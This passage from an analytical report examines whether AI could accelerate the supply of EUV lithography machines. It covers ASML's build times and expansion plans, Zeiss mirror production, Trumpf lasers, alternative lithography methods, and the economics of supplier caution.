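| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 4 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 years | 11 years |

Without the floor, the tenth round takes about 34 hours, and growth becomes infinite at four years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord takes this as a sign that something the model leaves out must limit growth before then. With the floor, computing power doubles once a year from the second round onwards, so the growth rate no longer rises.

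If every round takes q times as long as the one before, with q below 1, the infinite series has a finite sum of T_1/(1 − q), where T_1 is the length of the first round. That sum can still be large. If the first fab-building round takes four years and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, the total is 4/0.1 = 40 years, and the first three rounds alone take nearly 11. So a long loop that AI shortens only gradually would add little in the first decade, even if rounds had no minimum length.

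Even if each round takes at least a year, growth could keep speeding up if each round multiplied computing power by more than the last, for example by 2, then 4, then 16. Computing power still could not become infinite by any given date, because only a limited number of rounds would fit before then. Growth would settle at a constant rate only if the gain per round also stopped rising. This seems likely for fabs, since the gain depends on how much equipment one generation of factories can produce for the next.

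Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. He estimates that the loop takes decades for designing a successor to EUV lithography, months for finding a better way of training models, and seconds for some changes to the software around a model. A slow loop limits only the progress that depends on it, so chip designers could keep improving what existing machines print while a new kind of lithography was being developed. AI could also help shorten each loop considerably before it reached its minimum length.

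### Growth models and construction time

Some models combine software with hardware. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several areas of research. In the model, progress in one area makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not change the model's result if automation advances fast enough.

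Ord discusses this work among models that use differential equations, in which each improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately. These models leave out the time it takes to build a fab unless the modeller adds it. By Wei's figures, six years allows only one or two rounds of building and ramping up a fab. If fabs kept to that schedule, nearly all the growth in those six years would have to come from software, better chip designs and fabs already under way. The simulation is therefore better evidence that these kinds of research can reinforce one another than that chip supply would surge within six years.

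In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and everything it made was reinvested. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one holds. He estimates that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. He assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human work.

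Binder also responds to the objection that some jobs will still need people. If humans had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but extra workers can't speed up a step that has to wait for a chemical reaction.

His result applies to an economy that has already shifted its output towards machines and factories. Getting there takes longer, and he expects the first doubling to take several years for the economy's overall output and about four years for electricity generation. His figures for the whole economy are also weak evidence about fabs, which are a very small part of it and have unusually long lead times.

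Annual doubling would be much harder for an industry whose projects take four years. Its capacity would have to be 16 times larger in four years, so it would need 15 times its present capacity under construction at once. At 25% annual growth, it would need 1.4 times its present capacity under construction. If AI cut the lead time to two years, annual doubling would require only three times the present capacity under construction.

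Such growth would require just as many EUV machines even if lead times were shorter. If each machine supported the same capacity as it does now, ASML's deliveries would also have to double every year, from about 65 machines to more than 1,000 within four years.

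## How fast the output of EUV machines can rise

ASML expects to ship about 65 standard (low-NA) EUV machines in 2026, and its plans imply about 110 in 2028. (NA, or numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The newer High-NA machines handle a wider cone and print finer features.) That increase of almost 70% in two years is far short of annual doubling, but it is fast for a company whose customers wait more than a year for a machine. Much of the increase depends on building each machine in less time, so the plan also gives some evidence of how much of a long lead time has a physical cause.

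### From modules to a shipped machine

An EUV machine has 100,000 parts and weighs nearly 200 tons, according to Intel's *EUV*. ASML makes some of the main subsystems in California, Connecticut and Taiwan, and buys others, including the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Technicians put the machines together in cleanrooms in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, according to ASML's *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*.

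Engineers test the complete machine, partly dismantle it and ship it. According to Intel, one machine fills three Boeing 747 cargo planes and 20 trucks. A High-NA machine costs more than $400 million and ships in seven partly loaded 747s, according to CNBC's *Exclusive look at the creation of High NA* (2025). Technicians then reassemble and calibrate the machine at the fab, which takes months more.

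ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in July 2026 that testing is a large part of the work in the company's factory, according to the Dutch news agency ANP. This seems to have been true for a long time. An older article, Innovation Origins' *ASML puts 25 kilometres of piles under new cleanroom*, gives a few weeks for building a machine and about a year and a half for adjusting it. That last figure may include work that ASML's present figures leave out, but assembly was evidently the shorter part even then.

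The build time, from the start of production in the cleanroom to shipping, was about 22 weeks until recently, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, while the lead time from order to delivery is more than a year. The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) puts the lead time for chipmaking equipment generally at 18 months to two years. An EUV machine is therefore in ASML's cleanroom for less than half of the customer's wait, as it is on Coleman's figures.

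The wait for a machine has become more important as orders have piled up. By September 2026, customers had bought almost all the EUV machines ASML could make through 2027, according to Reuters. A chipmaker that ordered one in December 2026 would probably receive it in 2028, even if ASML could assemble that machine in a day.

### The plan for 2026 to 2028

ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. ASML has since raised its plans for the following years several times.

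| Date of the plan | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | At least 60 | At least 80 | – |
| July 2026 | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study |
| October 2026 | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, perhaps a dozen more |

The April figures come from MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) announced 30% more capacity for 2027 and said it was looking into another 30% for 2028.

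In April, chief executive Christophe Fouquet promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means" (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). By October he no longer thought the plan was enough, telling analysts that two increases of 30% "will not allow us to meet our customer demand". ASML might make an extra dozen machines for 2028 (Khaleej Times, 2026, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*).

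It is less clear how much the shortage will hold back chipmakers. TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to limit its expansion, though that was before Fouquet's admission. A Korean industry official told The Korea Times that "bottleneck" was too strong a word for the current situation, but that one could develop if demand stayed this high. A shortage would probably hurt TSMC, which is ASML's top customer and plans years ahead, less than latecomers such as Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is planning in Texas. However, Dassen said in July that ASML's expansion allowed for Terafab's needs (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*).

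ASML can grow this quickly partly because it prepared for an earlier boom. During the pandemic it could meet only about half of the demand for its machines, so it added manufacturing capacity that it could activate when needed. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) describes a plan from that time to go from 40 EUV machines a year to around 60. The head of the EUV factory, Sheila Leenders, said the hardest part was getting suppliers to expand. Three years later ASML was still delivering only 48 a year, and it will pass 60 in 2026.

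On the July 2026 earnings call, Dassen said that ASML and its suppliers had already invested heavily in the items with the longest lead times and were now getting as much as possible out of them (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). This kind of growth uses up spare capacity. Once every cabin and every supplier's production line is busy, further growth needs new ones, which take years to build. ASML began building a second large campus, in Eindhoven, on 8 September 2026 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). The first phase should open in 2029, so a machine from the new site is very unlikely to be printing chips for sale before 2030.

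Caution about demand also limits output. Shipments of ASML's immersion machines, an older type that prints many of the less critical layers, started slowly in 2026. Dassen explained that in 2025 ASML had asked Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers turned out to want. ASML expects to catch up and ship about 130 in the year, roughly as many as in 2025. Better forecasts would have helped, and AI might provide them, but ASML misjudged how much chipmakers would spend, which depended on decisions they had not yet made.

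The same uncertainty applies to the end of the decade. Some customers want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, but ASML has not yet accepted these orders while it checks whether the customers will be ready and whether it can deliver. It also requires down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Investors are sceptical about 2028 and 2029 too. If ASML built enough factory space for 200 machines a year and the AI boom then faded, much of that space would be empty.

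### Why a shorter build time raises output

ASML is working to cut the time it takes to build an EUV machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. This planned cut is the strongest evidence that output can rise without new buildings.

Little's law gives the effect on output. At 65 machines a year and 22 weeks each, the number of machines under construction at any moment is

65 × 22/52 = 27.5

so ASML needs about 27.5 build positions, each with room for one machine. If the build time falls to 15.5 weeks, the same positions can turn out

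27.5 × 52/15.5 ≈ 92 machines a year.

A 30% cut in build time therefore allows 42% more output. The next table applies the same calculation to other levels of output.

| Machines a year | Positions needed at 22 weeks | Positions needed at 15.5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27.5 | 19.4 |
| 85 | 36.0 | 25.3 |
| 110 | 46.5 | 32.8 |
| 122 | 51.6 | 36.4 |
| 200 | 84.6 | 59.6 |

On these figures, the faster build time alone is enough for ASML to build the 85 machines planned for 2027. To build 110, it would need five or six more positions, which it could get by moving other equipment out of the cabins. This fits Fouquet's July statement to analysts that ASML could achieve both increases in its existing buildings.

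The example is probably somewhat optimistic. ASML's build time was 22 weeks "a few quarters" before July 2026, when it was making fewer machines. If that was the build time in 2025, when ASML made 48 machines, it had only about 20 positions, which would produce 68 machines a year at 15.5 weeks each. Part of the time saved would then already have been used to raise output from 48 to 65, and reaching 110 would take 12 or 13 more positions instead of five or six, which would be hard to fit in without a new building.

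Building machines faster also won't raise output if parts are missing. In October Fouquet said that ASML's supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor, which suggests that space and build time in Veldhoven currently set the limit. At 110 or more machines a year, the supply of parts could become the limit.

### How ASML is saving the time, and whether it needed AI

Dassen described three measures. ASML is shortening its test protocols in consultation with its customers. It is moving prototypes and research tools out of some of the cabins so that every cabin can produce machines for sale. It is also asking its suppliers to look for similar savings in their own factories.

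Only the first and third of these can shorten the build time, since moving research tools adds positions instead. None of them requires any physical process in the machine to run faster. The tests were long because a faulty machine is extremely expensive for ASML and its customer, and because nobody had a strong reason to shorten them while output kept up with demand. "We see opportunities to reduce the testing protocol and still maintain quality," Dassen said, adding that customers were open to it. If ASML reaches its target, then up to six or seven of the 22 weeks were due to caution and habit.

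This supports the view of Davidson and Hadshar that long delays often have economic causes. It also shows that people can remove such delays without advanced AI once they have enough reason to, since the measures Dassen listed are ordinary factory management. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral AI in 2025, and ASML's *Strategic report* says the two will explore uses of AI in ASML's products, research and operations. But the partnership was at an early stage when the report came out, and Dassen's explanation of the shorter build time does not depend on it. So far, AI has sped up the production of EUV machines mainly by increasing chipmakers' demand for them.

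A more capable AI could take the same approach further. It could search ASML's test records from hundreds of machines for tests that rarely find a fault, or for early measurements that predict later test results. It could also schedule the work so that no machine stands idle waiting for a part or a specialist. How much time this could save depends on what takes up the remaining 15 weeks, and ASML has not published a breakdown. If a test has to run for days to show that the machine remains stable, better analysis saves time only if it can replace the test.

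If ASML shortens its tests, it may miss faults in Veldhoven that then turn up at the customer's fab, where repairs can take longer because the specialists and spare parts are further away. ASML's output would still rise, since the cabin would be free sooner for the next machine, but the customer would gain nothing if repairs took up the six and a half weeks saved in the factory.

### Why 30% more shipments is not 30% more capacity

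New EUV machines add to the installed base, which is all the EUV machines already working in fabs. This base is much larger than a year's shipments, so a 30% increase in a year's shipments raises total capacity by much less than 30%.

At the end of 2021, customers were using 127 EUV machines of the latest generation, according to Hofman. ASML planned at the time to raise output from 40 machines a year to about 60, but it delivered only 48 in 2025, so a reasonable guess for 2022 to 2024 is 40 to 50 a year. With the 48 delivered in 2025 and the 65 due in 2026, the total would reach between 360 and 390 by the end of 2026. An ASML manager told the logistics company DHL that almost every machine ASML has ever built still works, so few will have gone out of use. The table starts from 375 machines and assumes that all of them stay in use.

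| Year | Base if shipments stay at 65 | Growth | Base under ASML's plan | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 375 | 21% | 375 | 21% |
| 2027 | 440 | 17% | 460 | 23% |
| 2028 | 505 | 15% | 570 | 24% |

Shipments of EUV machines have to keep rising for the number in fabs to grow at a steady rate. If shipments stayed at 65 a year, that growth would fall from 21% to 15% by 2028. Two increases of about 30% in annual shipments would bring it to 24%, and would leave fabs with 13% more machines at the end of 2028 than constant shipments would. Another dozen machines in 2028 would raise that year's growth to between 26% and 27%. The machines also take time to install before they can print chips for sale.

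Added wafer capacity rises more than the number of machines shipped, because the newer models are faster. Dassen told analysts that shipments were planned to rise 30% in 2027, and that those machines would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the ones shipped in 2026. Total capacity will grow by much less, because the 45% compares only the capacity added in each year.

The growth in total capacity can be roughly estimated from the machines' speeds. ASML's *Strategic report* gives 230 wafers an hour for the model that will make up most of the 2027 shipments, and 160 for the one before it. If the machines already in fabs averaged 160, 85 new machines at 230 would add the capacity of 122 existing ones, and total capacity would grow by 33% in 2027. If the existing machines were already as fast as the new ones, it would grow by 23%. The real figure should lie between the two, before counting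 any upgrades to the older machines.

Wafer output also grows more slowly than EUV capacity, because chipmakers are using EUV for more layers in both processors and memory. Fouquet expects this to continue. If capacity grew by 28% while the average wafer needed 10% more EUV exposures, fabs could process only 16% more wafers. Some of the extra exposures replace several passes through older machines, which saves the fab time elsewhere, but they still use EUV capacity.

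Memory makers also buy EUV machines, which leaves fewer for making processors. They accounted for 49% of the value of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, counting all types of lithography machine. AI computers need both kinds of chip, so the machines used for memory can still add to the supply of AI hardware.

### Coleman's test of 200 machines a year

ASML's plan for 2028 leads to 110 machines, or a little over 120 with the extra dozen. Both totals are well short of Coleman's test, which requires more than 200 within two years.

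To build 200 machines a year at 15.5 weeks each, ASML would need about 60 build positions, nearly twice the 33 it needs for 110. With 33 positions, it would have to cut the build time again, to between eight and nine weeks. New cleanrooms could provide the extra positions, but the first phase at Eindhoven will not open until a year after Coleman's two years end. If output kept growing by 30% a year after 2028, it would pass 200 in 2031, or in 2030 if ASML manages the extra dozen machines.

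ASML's plan casts more doubt on Coleman's baseline than on his view of AI. The 85 machines ASML plans to ship in 2027 would be enough for 18.2% growth, the most he expects with very capable AI. ASML is increasing output by shortening tests and rearranging cleanrooms. Growth in chip supply could therefore reach the top of his range without the AI he imagined, if the rest of the industry keeps up.

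If ASML had the 33 positions it needs to build 110 machines a year, and AI helped it cut the build time from 15.5 weeks to 12, output could rise to 143 machines a year. With a build time of ten weeks, it could rise to about 170. The extra output would be far more useful than the few weeks taken off each customer's wait, but it would depend on suppliers delivering 30% to 55% more mirrors, lasers and other modules.

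### Whether another method could bypass EUV

Coleman also lists a different way of printing fine patterns, which would make ASML's output less important. The history of EUV suggests that developing such a method and producing the equipment in quantity would both be slow.

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and his audience at a 1986 conference was highly sceptical. ASML started its own programme in 1997. Researchers had also considered electron and ion beams, but ASML judged that EUV had the best chance of printing ever finer features at a price chipmakers could afford in mass production.

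| Step | Low-NA EUV | High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|
| ASML starts development | 1997 | About 2016 |
| First machines reach outside users | 2006 (prototypes) | 2023 |
| First use in commercial chips | 2019 | 2026 (Intel) |
| Years from start of development to first commercial use | 22 | About 10 |
| Planned use by other large chipmakers | – | 2028 (Samsung and SK Hynix), 2030 (TSMC) |

In Hofman's account of the 22 years, the light source took much longer to develop than the mirrors, which had looked like the greatest difficulty but which Zeiss got right fairly early. To print 125 wafers an hour, the machine needed 250 watts of EUV light, which meant hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each. After some early success, the team thought the job might be easier than expected, but then spent years dealing with setbacks. Jos Benschop, who led the programme, had once predicted volume production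 in 2006, which was 13 years too early.

ASML shipped a pre-production EUV machine to Samsung in 2010, nine years before the first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale. Chipmakers needed those years partly because the machine was still too slow, and partly because they had to adapt the resists, the masks that carry the pattern and the chip design software. Benschop describes this as constant feedback, in which each change affects the other parts of the process. AI could speed up the design work and help people learn more from each experiment, but someone would still have to build the parts and run the wafers.

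High-NA EUV has developed faster because it reuses much of what ASML learned the first time. Even so, this change to an existing technology took about ten years to reach its first commercial chips. In 2022, ASML expected volume production in 2025. Intel began using the machines for some of its laptop processors in 2026, and TSMC, which had questioned whether they were worth the price, plans to follow in 2030. By mid-2026, ten machines were running at four customers, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*. ASML aimed to have them available 90% of the time by the end of the year. It expects to sell only four or five in 2026, so they add little to the supply of chips for now.

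High-NA machines also print a smaller area in one exposure, a drawback for large AI processors that ASML wants to solve with 12-inch masks. According to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026), ASML expects a pilot line in 2031 and readiness for volume production by 2033, with 40% higher productivity if the rest of the industry cooperates. So the company that knows the technology best allows about seven years for a larger mask, which is a much smaller change than a new kind of lithography. Brighter light sources also take years to raise output. ASML had demonstrated a 1,000-watt source by April 2026, and expects it to make 330 wafers an hour possible by 2031.

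Several companies besides ASML are working on other approaches. In 2023, Canon began selling a machine for nanoimprint lithography, which presses a tiny mould into the resist instead of projecting light onto it. Canon delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. The method does not need EUV light or mirrors, but the mould touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can damage the mould and spoil the chips that follow. Lining up each layer accurately enough is also difficult.

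Substrate, an American start-up, announced in October 2025 that it was developing lithography with X-rays from a particle accelerator and aimed to produce chips in volume in 2028. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and can print very fine features. IBM and others spent years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s without getting it into mass production. To meet its target, Substrate would have to go from a public announcement to volume production in about three years, whereas ASML took nine years to go from a pre-production EUV machine to commercial chips.

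Another start-up, xLight, wants to make EUV light with a free-electron laser, which uses a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets. A brighter source could help each machine print more wafers. But chipmakers would still need the rest of the EUV machine, including its mirrors and the stages that move the wafer, so the laser could increase the output of ASML's machines but wouldn't replace them. As of September 2026, every large leading-edge chipmaker planned to use ASML's next generation of machines, according to Reuters.

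Once a new method worked, manufacturers would still have to mass-produce the machines for it. ASML shipped its hundredth EUV machine in December 2020, ten years after the first pre-production model. If AI found a promising alternative in December 2026 and helped develop it twice as fast as High-NA was developed, the first commercial chips would appear around the end of 2031. Only a handful of the new machines would exist by then, while fabs would probably have more than 1,000 EUV machines if ASML's output kept growing by 30% a year.

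## Mirrors, lasers and other parts from specialised suppliers

Every EUV machine needs its own set of mirrors from Zeiss, and a single mirror takes months to make. Zeiss's chip division, Carl Zeiss SMT, is ASML's only supplier of optics and can build the complete optical systems at only two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. If slow physical processes limit the supply of EUV machines, they probably do so in mirror production.

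The optics of a standard machine weigh about 3.5 tons and have more than 35,000 parts, according to Zeiss's *New light for digitalization*. The mirrors have to be extremely smooth. If an EUV mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre, while a household mirror enlarged to that size would have bumps five metres high, according to a comparison by Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues (2022) in *ZEISS EUV Optics*. Germany is roughly 850 km long, so the highest bump on an EUV mirror half a metre wide would be about 0.06 nm, or about a quarter of the width of a silicon atom.

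### How Zeiss makes a mirror

Bihr and colleagues, who work at Zeiss, list four steps in making a mirror: grinding, polishing, ion-beam figuring and coating. Grinding cuts the block to roughly the right curve, and polishing smooths out the damage grinding leaves. In ion-beam figuring, a beam of charged atoms knocks material off the surface, staying longer over spots that are too high. A coating machine then deposits more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick, which together reflect EUV light that a bare surface would absorb. Engineers measure the mirror's shape and roughness along the way, and finally how much light it reflects.

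Engineers polish each mirror in rounds. After each round, they measure the surface to find the remaining bumps and decide where to remove material next. The rounds on one mirror cannot overlap, because each correction depends on the errors left by the one before. Engineers also have to avoid cutting too deep at any spot, because they would then have to lower the whole surface around it.

| Part of the work | What takes the time | What better analysis could improve |
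|---|---|---|
| Grinding and polishing | The removal rate, since working faster risks cracks, heat and a rougher surface | Settings closer to the safe limit |
| Ion-beam figuring | The removal rate of the beam and the amount of material to remove | Beam paths that leave smaller errors |
| Measuring | Moving the mirror, pumping out air, letting the temperature settle, repeating readings | Processing the readings, and perhaps needing fewer of them |
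| Coating | Depositing more than 100 layers in order | Fewer faulty coatings |
| Rework | Repeating earlier steps to correct errors | Fewer rounds |

Zeiss's public descriptions do not break down the months by step, so it is unclear how much of that time is physically unavoidable. Even the removal rate depends partly on the equipment, since a stronger beam, or several beams on one mirror, could remove material faster if the surface stayed cool and smooth enough.

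Mirrors for High-NA machines take longer to make than standard ones. They are about twice as large and ten times as heavy, and take around a year, according to Zeiss's *High-NA-EUV Lithography*. Given the weight, "twice as large" probably means twice as wide. That gives four times the surface, so the same beam would need four times as long to remove the same depth of material. Zeiss measures each mirror several times during production, in a vacuum chamber five metres across and ten metres long. The measuring device inside weighs about 150 tons, and Thomas Stammler, the division's technology chief, calls it the most complex machine Zeiss has ever built.

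### How better prediction could save a round

AI could help most by reducing the number of times a mirror has to be measured and corrected. If engineers could predict exactly how much material a polishing tool or ion beam would remove at each point, one correction would be enough. In practice some error remains, so they have to measure and correct the mirror again.

A simple model shows how the number of rounds depends on the accuracy of the prediction. If each round leaves a fraction f of the previous error, then after n rounds the remaining error is

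error after n rounds = starting error × fⁿ

The table assumes that the error has to shrink 1,000-fold. The percentages are illustrative, not Zeiss's own.

| Error left by each round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 3% | 2 |

Cutting the leftover error from 20% to 10% saves two rounds out of five. Halving it again, to 5%, saves none, although the mirror ends up well inside the tolerance. The gains also stop once the leftover error is as small as the measurement uncertainty, because nobody can correct a bump that the instruments can't detect. Zeiss would still want to measure the finished mirror, however good the prediction, before it went into a machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

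Fewer rounds could also raise output. Suppose the measuring chamber is the bottleneck and each mirror goes into it after every round. With three visits per mirror instead of five, the chamber could handle 67% more mirrors. If the coating machines were the bottleneck, each mirror would be ready sooner, but Zeiss would not make more of them.

Zeiss has probably found many of these savings already for standard mirrors. According to Bihr and colleagues, it had delivered more than 180 optical systems for standard EUV machines by June 2022, which gave its engineers a lot of data on how the tools behave. More may be left to gain on High-NA mirrors, which Zeiss has made in much smaller numbers.

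### Adding capacity takes longer than making a mirror

Zeiss can make more mirrors a year by working on more at once, even if each one takes just as long. If a set of mirrors takes nine months, which is a guess consistent with Zeiss's "months", then by Little's law making 65 sets a year means having about 49 in production at any time. Supplying 110 machines a year would mean having about 83, and Zeiss would need enough polishing machines, measuring equipment, cleanroom space and trained people for all of them. If it cut the time per set to six months, it could supply 110 machines a year with 55 sets in production, only about six more than it has now on these assumptions.

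Adding equipment and people takes much longer than making one mirror. In 2022, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said Zeiss would have to extend its factories and cleanrooms and hire specialists. After that expansion, the optics could still take up to 12 months to go through production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Litho Machine Maker Could Be Major Chip Bottleneck Until 2024*.

In May 2022, Zeiss broke ground on an expansion at Oberkochen that will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. The first new building, which contains offices, opened in July 2026. The others will open in stages, according to Zeiss (2026). The company is also building a factory in Wetzlar. TSMC took less than four years to plan its fab in Kaohsiung, build it and start volume production, which suggests that construction technique was not the only thing that determined how long the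 work at Oberkochen took. Zeiss may have had less reason to hurry, because ASML was selling far fewer EUV machines than it had planned when the work began.

Hiring skilled people may be harder than adding floor space. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* warns that engineers with the necessary expertise are scarce and rarely found in other industries, and that suppliers have the same problem. AI could help by guiding less experienced staff through measurements and corrections, but they would still need practice with the equipment.

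ASML has financed much of the expansion. At the end of 2025 Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans, up from €1.44 billion a year earlier, and ASML had paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics, according to Tom's Hardware. The loans and advance payments together equal about 70% of the €4.41 billion that ASML spent at Zeiss SMT in 2025. Since May 2025 the loans for new capacity have been interest-free. Zeiss repays them over seven or 15 years, in instalments that vary with its revenue. If orders fell, Zeiss would presumably repay more slowly, so ASML carries part of the risk of building too much capacity.

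### Whether Zeiss limits ASML's output

ASML has given apparently contradictory accounts of whether Zeiss is a bottleneck. In its 2025 annual report, ASML told investors that its output of lithography systems was "limited by the production capacity" of Zeiss SMT. Khaleej Times reported that Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, assured investors in October 2026 that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor.

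The two statements cover different machines as well as different dates. The annual report refers to all of ASML's lithography systems, including the older types, which use lenses from Zeiss. ASML had asked Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers wanted in 2026, so a shortage of lenses could delay those machines while EUV mirrors were plentiful. The annual report's statement also comes from a list of risks, where a company has good reason to describe its dependence on a supplier strongly.

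Zeiss may also have had spare EUV capacity. In April 2022 ASML planned to have capacity for 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025, plus about 20 High-NA ones, according to Svět hardware's *ASML dokáže letos splnit jen 60 procent objednávek na DUV*. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025. If Zeiss had prepared for most of the 90, it could supply optics for the about 85 machines planned for 2027 with little further expansion.

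A bottleneck can also move from ASML to a supplier. Suppose Zeiss can make 90 sets of mirrors a year. If ASML takes 22 weeks to build a machine, its cabins can turn out about 65 a year, so Zeiss is not the limit. If the build time falls to 15 or 16 weeks, the same cabins can turn out about 92, which is close to Zeiss's limit. Further gains at ASML's Veldhoven factory would then not increase output unless Zeiss made more mirrors.

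ASML was still working to build machines faster in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*. It probably would not have made this a priority if machines were sitting unfinished for lack of mirrors. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that a Zeiss executive told Bloomberg the company could meet the rising demand and expand further if necessary.

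These assurances are more reliable for 2027 than for 2028. If mirrors take nine months and ASML then needs another 15 weeks, Zeiss has to start the mirrors for a machine about 13 months before it ships, not counting the time to assemble the optics. By October 2026 Zeiss was therefore already working on mirrors for machines due in late 2027, and Fouquet could see their progress. Zeiss had not yet started on most of the mirrors for 2028, when ASML hopes to ship 110 machines or more. According to van Gerven, Zeiss has also held up EUV production twice before, first in the late 2010s, when chipmakers began ordering the machines in quantity, and again during the pandemic.

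### Lasers from Trumpf

Trumpf, a family company near Stuttgart, supplies the laser that turns tin droplets into plasma. It has no competitor for this part, just as Zeiss has none for the mirrors. But making the laser is mostly assembly and testing, so production is easier to expand than Zeiss's. *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026) reports that each laser takes about ten weeks to assemble. Trumpf would therefore have 12 or 13 in assembly at any time if it made 65 a year, and 25 if it made 130.

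Trumpf plans to expand by more than ASML's targets seem to require. In September 2026 its technology chief, Berthold Schmidt, announced that it would triple its capacity to produce EUV lasers within two years, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片需求強勁 創浦：兩年內EUV雷射產出能力增至三倍*. Two months later he spoke of a doubling within two years for the whole chip division, which also makes plasma generators for other equipment. That plan includes more than 200 new jobs, according to WNOZ's *Bericht*. Even a doubling from 65 lasers to 130 would cover the 122 machines that ASML might build in 2028.

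Trumpf has expanded at this speed before. In 2015 it planned to construct almost 34,000 square metres of new buildings for its EUV business over two years, at a cost of more than €70 million, according to Laser Focus World's *TRUMPF invests nearly $80M in EUV laser facility in Ditzingen* (2015). The current expansion could be slower because it coincides with a change of product. Trumpf's next laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons, and series production was due to start in 2026, according to Photonics Online (2025).

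Trumpf also depends on specialised suppliers. Its laser beam passes through windows of synthetic diamond, which absorbs very little of the light and conducts heat well. The American company II-VI grows these windows from gas. There is a physical limit to how fast a diamond can grow, but II-VI can run more growth chambers in parallel, and it added capacity for Trumpf in 2018, according to Frontier | Winston. The minimum time needed to make one part therefore doesn't cap yearly output, provided the supplier expands early enough.

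Parts that are much easier to make can also delay a machine. In October 2026 Suss Microtec, a German maker of chipmaking equipment, lowered the top of its sales forecast for the year from €485 million to €425 million, despite a record order book. It blamed a factory move and a tight supply of some components, according to dpa-AFX's *Chipzulieferer Suss Microtec verlagert Produktion*. AI might well prevent such shortages by spotting them earlier or finding another supplier, but it is much less likely to find another supplier of EUV mirrors.

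### Why suppliers are slow to expand

Suppliers hesitate to expand because they could lose a lot of money if demand fades. In 2022, for example, ASML expected to be able to make about 710 lithography machines in 2025, including older types. It sold 327 in 2025, down from 449 in 2023 and 418 in 2024, according to the company. A supplier that had prepared to make parts for 710 machines would have had more than half of that capacity idle.

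Trumpf's orders fell for three years, and it made a loss in the third, before orders rose 6.6% in the year to June 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Trumpf macht wieder Gewinn*. Its EUV business did better than the rest, but the company has just cut jobs and will think carefully before adding capacity to meet demand that might not last.

Long construction times make suppliers more cautious about expanding. Suppose a new production line costs €100 million and earns €20 million a year while customers need it. Suppose also that the boom will either last another ten years or end within two.

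| Time to build the line | Earnings if the boom lasts ten years | Earnings if it ends within two years | Chance of a long boom needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 × €20m = €120m | €0 | 83% |
| 2 years | 8 × €20m = €160m | €0 | 63% |

With a four-year wait, the supplier should invest only if it is at least 83% sure that the boom will last, but with a two-year wait the threshold falls to 63%. So if AI shortened construction, suppliers might also decide to expand sooner, which would save more time than faster construction alone. This gives some support to Davidson and Hadshar's view that the causes of delay reinforce one another and could shrink together.

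Customers can take on part of this risk, which better forecasts cannot remove. If a customer agreed to pay €40 million of the line's cost whatever happened, the supplier would need only a 50% chance of a long boom, even if the line took four years to build. ASML takes on some of Zeiss's risk through loans and advance payments, and protects itself with the down payments it now demands from chipmakers.

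Chipmakers have become more willing to make such commitments because their own customers are signing long-term agreements with them, Fouquet explained in ASML's *Transcript video Q2 2026* (2026). AI companies' willingness to sign multi-year agreements therefore affects how many mirrors Zeiss prepares to polish. But lead times are so long that the supply of equipment in late 2026 mostly reflects orders from around 2025, according to The Korea Times. At that time, the number of machines ASML sold was still falling.

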